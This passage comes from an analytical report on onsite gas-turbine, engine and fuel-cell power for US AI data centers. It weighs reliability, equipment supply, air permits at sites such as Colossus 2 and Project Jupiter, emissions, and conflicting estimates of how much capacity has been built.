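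Industry contacts told SemiAnalysis that Bloom installs about two megawatts of supercapacitors for every three megawatts of fuel cells. At that ratio, the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, roughly 28 times the largest existing installation (58 MW). Both reports can be true if Bloom includes the supercapacitors in its own package, so that the customer buys nothing separately, though someone still has to make and pay for them.

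### The case against off-grid reliability

Tim Hade, the Voltus executive who disputed the grid forecast, calls every off-grid data center "a science experiment". He said in Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* that no off-grid data center above 500 MW was operating anywhere, and that the only one ever built, Colossus, had since joined the grid.

Hade attributes about 80% of the difficulty to the electrical equipment between the power plant and the computers, and says too few people know how to design it. Engineers would normally start from a year of load data, down to the millisecond, but he told Latitude Media in April 2026 that nobody has that for a gigawatt training site.

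Jigar Shah argued on the same podcast as Hade that designers keep discovering missing parts, and that each one adds about $10 per megawatt-hour, or 1 cent per kWh. Three of these parts would raise the earlier turbine estimate of 5.9 cents per kWh by about half.

Occam Edge reviewed twelve projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that use onsite generators as their main power supply. Its basic test was whether a site could keep its computers on if its largest running generator failed at peak load. None of the projects had published that calculation, its battery specifications, or a test of the system that coordinates the batteries with the generators.

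Only Crusoe's campus for Microsoft in Abilene had enough published figures to compare generation with load. It has 900 MW of generators for 672 MW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.34. If it needs 1.4–1.5 times its IT capacity at peak, as Pandey and colleagues assume for Texas, the load would be 940–1,010 MW, more than the generators could supply even if all of them were running. Presumably the campus has more efficient cooling or another source of power, but the published figures don't confirm this.

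Occam Edge acknowledges that owners and lenders may hold the missing documents privately, and that most of the twelve projects hadn't started operating. Its review is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check these plants, but it does little to show that the plants are unreliable.

Small isolated grids can survive the loss of a large power plant, but they remain vulnerable to blackouts. When the Hawaiian island of Kauai lost a plant supplying 60% of its power, batteries responded within 50 milliseconds and the utility cut off less than 4% of demand. About two years later, the failure of one station blacked out the whole island.

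### Breakdowns in 2026

Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and several said cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers. One unnamed expert said turbines at Colossus had cracked, and an executive at a hydrogen company described cracks at smaller sites in the UK. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, didn't respond to Malik. The claim about Colossus comes from a single source, but it fits the shaft wear that Holbrook and colleagues describe.

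The Abilene data center went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview. These outages are weak evidence about off-grid power, since the site has a grid connection and some of the problems were with cooling.

A clearer case is a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, which lost its onsite turbines in July 2026. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* reports that the site's backup generators ran for nearly 24 hours. The backup worked, but a resident complained about the noise and pollution. Many of the newer AI sites have no backup.

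Maintenance may be part of the problem. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes developers calling large power companies for help with broken turbines because the developers have no maintenance experts of their own.

Malik's article cites a person involved in financing data centers who said some are available only about 80% of the time. At $10–12 million per megawatt a year, a 200 MW site with that much downtime would lose $400–480 million annually. In two and a half years, this would cancel the $1.0–1.2 billion gained by opening six months early. However, the source is anonymous, and the figure covers AI data centers generally, so the downtime can't be attributed to onsite power.

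### How much uptime do AI companies need?

SemiAnalysis mainly replies that customers now accept more downtime. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for just 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year, and have no backup generators. Training can restart from its last saved point after an interruption. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it still got more than 90% of the possible training time despite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Nearly all of these came from ordinary hardware and software faults, and a few power failures would have added little to the disruption.

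Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that tolerance for outages now extends to inference, but this fits badly with SemiAnalysis's own revenue figures. They put backup generators at about $1 million per megawatt and the gain in uptime at roughly one "nine", for example from 99% to 99.9%, or 0.9% of the year. At cloud rental rates, that gain is worth about $100,000 per megawatt annually, so the generators take around ten years to pay for themselves. At the $100 million per megawatt that Holbrook and colleagues claim for inference, they take just over a year, so the case for tolerating outages weakens as the computing becomes more valuable.

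Customers may also be accepting lower targets because, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write, they "have nowhere to go". If so, the targets could rise again once power is easier to get.

Microsoft still requires 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of outages a year, from a 2.67 GW campus that Chevron and Joulent are developing in West Texas. Joulent's chief executive told Malik that the extra engineering had delayed the first power from 2027 to 2028. Holbrook and colleagues cite Microsoft's Atlanta site as an example of greater tolerance for outages, but the site's target is still 99.99%, and it relies on an unusually dependable grid connection.

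The other reply is that the technology is already in use. Holbrook and colleagues estimate the IT capacity of US data centers running on behind-the-meter power at about 3 GW, although they call this figure current in one place and a forecast for the end of 2026 in another. According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, the plant for Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, had about 1,775 MW of turbines by July 2026.

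This doesn't directly contradict Hade, who was counting only off-grid sites. Installed capacity also doesn't measure how often the power fails. Shackelford, with 1.4 GW of computers and no grid connection, will be a better test if its owners publish how well it runs.

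## What slows the build-out, and how much has been built

A company that accepts the reliability risks still has to finance the plant, buy the machines, get an air permit and bring in gas. Money is often the first obstacle. Developers could once start a large grid-connected site with a few million dollars, but an off-grid site needs billions for its power plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible start date, and developers can't offer a date until they have paid deposits on the machines.

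### Why turbine makers expanded cautiously

Pandey and colleagues say a major reason for the gas turbine industry's caution is that it has been through two slumps in 25 years. Between 1997 and 2002, parts of the US deregulated electricity, new power companies ordered turbines in bulk, and many people expected the internet to use huge amounts of power. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001. Then the dot-com bubble burst, the energy trader Enron collapsed, and orders plunged. From 2006 to 2016, GE recovered to about 20 GW a year and Siemens to about 15 GW, but both fell below 10 GW between 2017 and 2022.

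In December 2025 GE Vernova, GE's former power business, was planning to produce 24 GW of gas turbines a year. Siemens Energy was aiming for more than 30 GW a year by 2028–2030. Neither planned to expand its factories. Together the two targets total about 54 GW a year, less than GE alone shipped in 2001.

Even a turbine manufacturer willing to expand faster would have trouble getting blades. The blades spin fast in very hot gas, so foundries make them from nickel alloys containing scarce metals such as rhenium and yttrium, and often grow each blade as a single crystal. China restricts yttrium exports. Four companies (Precision Castparts, Howmet, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters) make most Western blades, and they also supply the makers of civilian and military jet engines. They are much smaller than their customers, and the last turbine slump hit them at the same time as the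 pandemic's slump in aviation. They have the most to lose if they expand and AI demand then collapses.

Piston engines run cooler and consist mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, so their makers can expand more easily. Fuel cells don't need turbine blades. The manufacturers' expansion plans reflect these differences. The table combines figures from Pandey and colleagues, Holbrook and colleagues, and *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 survey of 59 projects by Thomas, the founder of Cleanview.

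| Maker | Product | Planned output | Date of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Turbines | 24 GW a year | December 2025 |
| Siemens Energy | Turbines | From about 20 to over 30 GW a year by 2028–2030 | December 2025 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Turbines | 30% more | December 2025 |
| Caterpillar | Large engines | Nearly three times the 2024 level | September 2026 |
| INNIO | Engines | From 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030 | September 2026 |
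| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | From 1 to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 | June 2026 |
| Boom Supersonic | Turbines | 4 GW a year by 2030 | June 2026 |

As recently as December 2025, Caterpillar planned only to double its engine output. Bloom's target is modest relative to its data center orders, which total 3.8 GW, or nearly two years of production at the target rate.

### New suppliers and resold turbines

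Some companies offered alternatives to the established turbine makers. Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company that used to build Mitsubishi's designs, started making its own large turbine and sold 1.9 GW of them to xAI. ProEnergy rebuilds airliner engines, so it depends on the supply of old ones. That supply could grow. EIA has estimated that engines in the US Air Force's aircraft graveyard in Arizona could generate up to 40 GW, although most have sat unused for over a decade and their condition is uncertain.

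Boom Supersonic is the riskiest of the three because it has never sold a power turbine. Crusoe ordered 29 units of 42 MW each for $1.25 billion, or about $1,000 per kW before installation. In December 2025, Boom planned to make 200 MW of turbines in 2027 and 1 GW in 2028. Even if Boom meets that schedule, Crusoe's order will take all of its output through 2028. In June 2026, Thomas still expected the first deliveries in 2027.

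Engine makers have provided most of the relief, because the first open slots for turbines are now past 2030. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts in December 2025 and 22 in September 2026. This counts in the report's favor, since the turbine shortage did not lead to a shortage of generators.

Some of the turbine shortage may be artificial. Holbrook and colleagues report that speculators have paid deposits on turbines without having a data center to put them in, and that failed projects are also releasing turbines. Both supply the resale market, where Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noted in June that supply was surging. If that continues, the premium for a resold place in the queue should shrink.

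Other equipment could delay a plant even after its generators arrive. The transformers that connect generators to high-voltage lines take three to four years to arrive, about twice as long as before. Holbrook and colleagues also forecast a shortage of 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. Engine plants need electricians, so they compete for staff with the data centers they will power.

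### How air permits work

Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. US regulators decide which permit a plant needs by calculating how much it would emit in a year of running flat out. A plant made up of simple gas turbines or engines that could emit 250 tons of any one regulated pollutant faces a full federal review, with air-quality modeling, strict pollution controls and public comment. Holbrook and colleagues give an example of a 250 MW plant with good pollution controls, which emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh:

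250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million grams, or about 241 US tons

The plant would reach the 250-ton threshold at about 259 MW, so almost any gigawatt site that burns gas exceeds it. The threshold is lower in areas with poor air quality, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons. The same machines would reach that at 26 MW.

The Clean Air Act requires a permit decision within a year of a complete application, but nobody publishes national figures on how long the reviews take. A developer can avoid the full review by accepting a binding limit on running hours or fuel. That works for backup generators, but a plant that is a site's only source of power can't cut its running hours by much.

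Modern turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of full output. Swings in AI computers' power demand can push them below that level, where emissions jump, and the application has to account for this.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven plant

xAI's second Memphis data center is in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site on the other side, in Southaven, which put the air permit in the hands of Mississippi regulators instead of those in Memphis.

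Mississippi treated xAI's trailer-mounted turbines as temporary and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, its Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. At the rate in the example above, such a plant would emit about 1,160 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

The Memphis project drew intense criticism from residents and local officials, according to Thomas, and opponents are challenging the Mississippi exemption in federal court. Mississippi based that exemption on a state rule. Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay at a site for less than a year, but in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that turbines above roughly 1 MW, measured by fuel use, must meet a federal emission standard. The legal battles over xAI's turbines were still going on in late November 2026, according to an MIT Technology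 Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

xAI's plant had about 1,775 MW of turbines by July, more than the 1,200 MW covered by the March permit. The extra turbines are presumably temporary. xAI got power quickly partly by running turbines before it had a permit for them, and other developers can't count on doing the same until the courts have ruled.

### Project Jupiter

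Oracle's Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for OpenAI, took a more conventional route and has had more trouble. In November 2025 its developers applied for permits for two gas plants, each designed to keep its emissions just below 250 tons a year. The western plant was to have 54 turbines. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers offered to limit it to 248.9.

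New Mexico's environment department replied that it couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, and the department said it intended to approve them. After receiving 7,155 public comments, the state agreed to hold a hearing. On 27 April 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and said they would use 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells instead. The new design would emit about 37 tons a year, 92% less than the two limits combined.

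On 23 August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding without ruling on the application, and on 1 September it unanimously refused to lift the stay. The stay was still in place on 10 September, and the department's decision was due by 23 November.

Jupiter also has no gas yet. Its pipeline was due to open on 15 August 2026, but by then Transwestern, the pipeline company, still had no approved route. Transwestern now aims for 1 February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues consider that unlikely, because none of the 33 comparable pipelines they tracked won federal approval as fast as this one would need to. They expect gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

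Fuel cell plants can get permits quickly in some places. Texas approved a proposed 560 MW plant in 26 days for a fee of $900. But Holbrook and colleagues point out that such a permit doesn't show that a project has a customer, financing or gas. Even a 73 MW fuel cell plant for Amazon in Hilliard, Ohio, has faced an appeal from the city.

A late permit can delay a data center's revenue as well as its power plant. Nebius has a five-year, $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with 300 MW of computing in New Jersey. Seven of its nine deliveries depended on an onsite gas plant opening in 2026, and Nebius struggled to get the air permit. The contract is worth $11.6 million per megawatt a year, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $10–12 million.

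### Emissions and the gas supply

Onsite plants usually emit more carbon dioxide than the grid, because about 40% of US electricity comes from nuclear and renewable sources and few of the planned plants use efficient combined-cycle turbines. The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the planned US plants would emit 345 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, according to Newsroom America. That is 152 million tons more than if the data centers used grid power.

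BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) puts the increase in emissions at 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total, while *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives twice that. The two may count different emissions. If 152 million tons is 10% of the sector's emissions, the plants' full 345 million tons is about 23%. Both figures assume that developers build everything they have announced, which is unlikely. BloombergNEF also warns that plants meant to be temporary may keep running for years because they are cheap to operate once built.

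The US has plenty of gas, but a plant needs a pipeline with guaranteed capacity, and often a second source in case the first fails. In Texas, where a pipeline within the state needs only the state regulator's approval, some data center developers build their own. Elsewhere, a pipeline can take much longer. A 13-mile line in Louisiana, which will supply a utility's power plants serving Meta, is due to open 19 months after its builder applied to federal regulators.

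At full output, 75 GW of engines would burn about 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day, the capacity of 15 pipelines like the one in Louisiana. This estimate uses the ratio of gas to power in the contract used earlier to estimate engine efficiency. Actual use would be lower because some of the machines would be spares.

Higher gas prices would hurt data centers less than they would hurt households. An increase of $1 per million BTU would cost a 200 MW site with turbines about $17 million a year, less than 1% of its revenue. Matthias Fripp of Energy Innovation, a climate policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that data centers' extra demand for gas could raise prices for the roughly 60% of American households that heat or cook with it.

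### How much has been built

Published figures range from 1.1 GW to 189 GW, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source and date | What it counts | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, June 2026 | Generators in operation | 2.0 |
| Cleanview, June 2026 | Power plants under construction | 1.1 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | IT capacity running on onsite power by the end of 2026 | about 3 |
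| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Binding orders for generators | 75 |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | Generators in operation | 4.9 |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | Under construction | 15.8 |
| MIT Technology Review, October 2026 | All announced plants | over 115 |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026 | Planned gas plants at data centers | 189 |

The 189 GW figure comes from Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*, which quotes a summary of work by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor. Martos, writing for Global Energy Monitor in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, reports that all US gas plants in development, including those for utilities, total 378 GW. Thomas says only about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 35 GW of the 115 GW would operate.

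SemiAnalysis and Cleanview seem to agree on how much onsite gas power is running, since SemiAnalysis's 3 GW measures computers and Cleanview's 4.9 GW measures generators. The Shackelford County campus has 1.64 GW of generators for each GW of computers, and at that ratio 3 GW of computers would need 4.9 GW of generators. The exact match is partly luck, because the ratio varies from site to site.

Thomas and SemiAnalysis also give different figures for individual sites. Thomas lists 620 engines and 2.58 GW at Shackelford, while SemiAnalysis lists "over five hundred" engines and 2.3 GW.

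Cleanview's construction figures are hard to compare over time. In June, Thomas counted 1.1 GW of power plants under construction, or 7.8 GW including plants where work had begun anywhere on the campus. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that construction had roughly quadrupled since June. Quadrupling 1.1 GW would give about 4.4 GW, but Cleanview reported 15.8 GW a month later. Cleanview has probably changed its definition, so growth since June may be closer to twofold, measured from 7.8 GW.

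SemiAnalysis says its total of 75 GW includes only binding orders for specific AI projects, and that about 20 GW of it arrived in the second quarter of 2026. The total is more than three times the capacity Cleanview counts as running or under construction. Some of the gap is normal, because companies order machines long before they break ground, but a buyer with machines may never build. Fermi America acquired hundreds of megawatts of turbines for a huge campus in Texas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi had no tenant by June 2026 and that satellite images had shown no noticeable construction for months.

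### Forty gigawatts by 2028?

In the title of their June report, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues ask whether the US is heading "towards 40GW+" of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028. They don't say whether they mean the start or the end of 2028, but only the end is compatible with their other numbers. They forecast 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, which at a steady growth rate means about 30 GW in 2027 and 42 GW in 2028. Going from 3 GW to 40 GW by the start of 2028 would take more onsite power than all the new data centers of 2027 could use. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would mean using onsite power for about half of the new data center capacity of 2027 and 2028.

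Tim Hade objects that projects take 36–48 months. At that pace, a project started at the time of the June forecast would open between mid-2029 and mid-2030. To open by the end of 2028, a project would have had to start by the end of 2025 if it took 36 months, or by the end of 2024 if it took 48. By Thomas's count, developers had announced only about 7 GW by the end of 2024 and about 64 GW by the end of 2025.

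Some projects have moved much faster than Hade's range. Crusoe registered its first turbines at Abilene in August 2024 and finished installing them in January 2026, 17 months later. Shackelford was about to start up 11 months after Oracle announced its order for the engines, although most of its power isn't due until 2027. Hade's range is closer to the timeline of a large campus that runs into trouble. Jupiter, for example, will have taken about 31 months from its first permit application if it reaches full power in mid-2028.

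In June, Cleanview expected 2.8–3.2 GW of generators to be running by the end of 2026 and 5–13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on delays. The November count of 4.9 GW is above the first range and just below the second, a year early. Unless the new tracking method inflated the count, Cleanview was too pessimistic about the near term.

But even the top of its range is far below SemiAnalysis's forecast. Going from 13 GW to 40 GW by the end of 2028 would mean adding 27 GW in a year, nearly three times the most that Thomas thought possible in 2027. If the 40 GW refers to computers, as the title suggests, they would need about 66 GW of generators at Shackelford's ratio. Cleanview counted about 21 GW running or under construction in November 2026, so developers would have to start and finish another 45 GW in about two years, which looks unachievable. If the 40 GW refers to generators, they would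 have to add another 19 GW, which is possible if engine and fuel cell makers deliver on time and few permits end up like Jupiter's.
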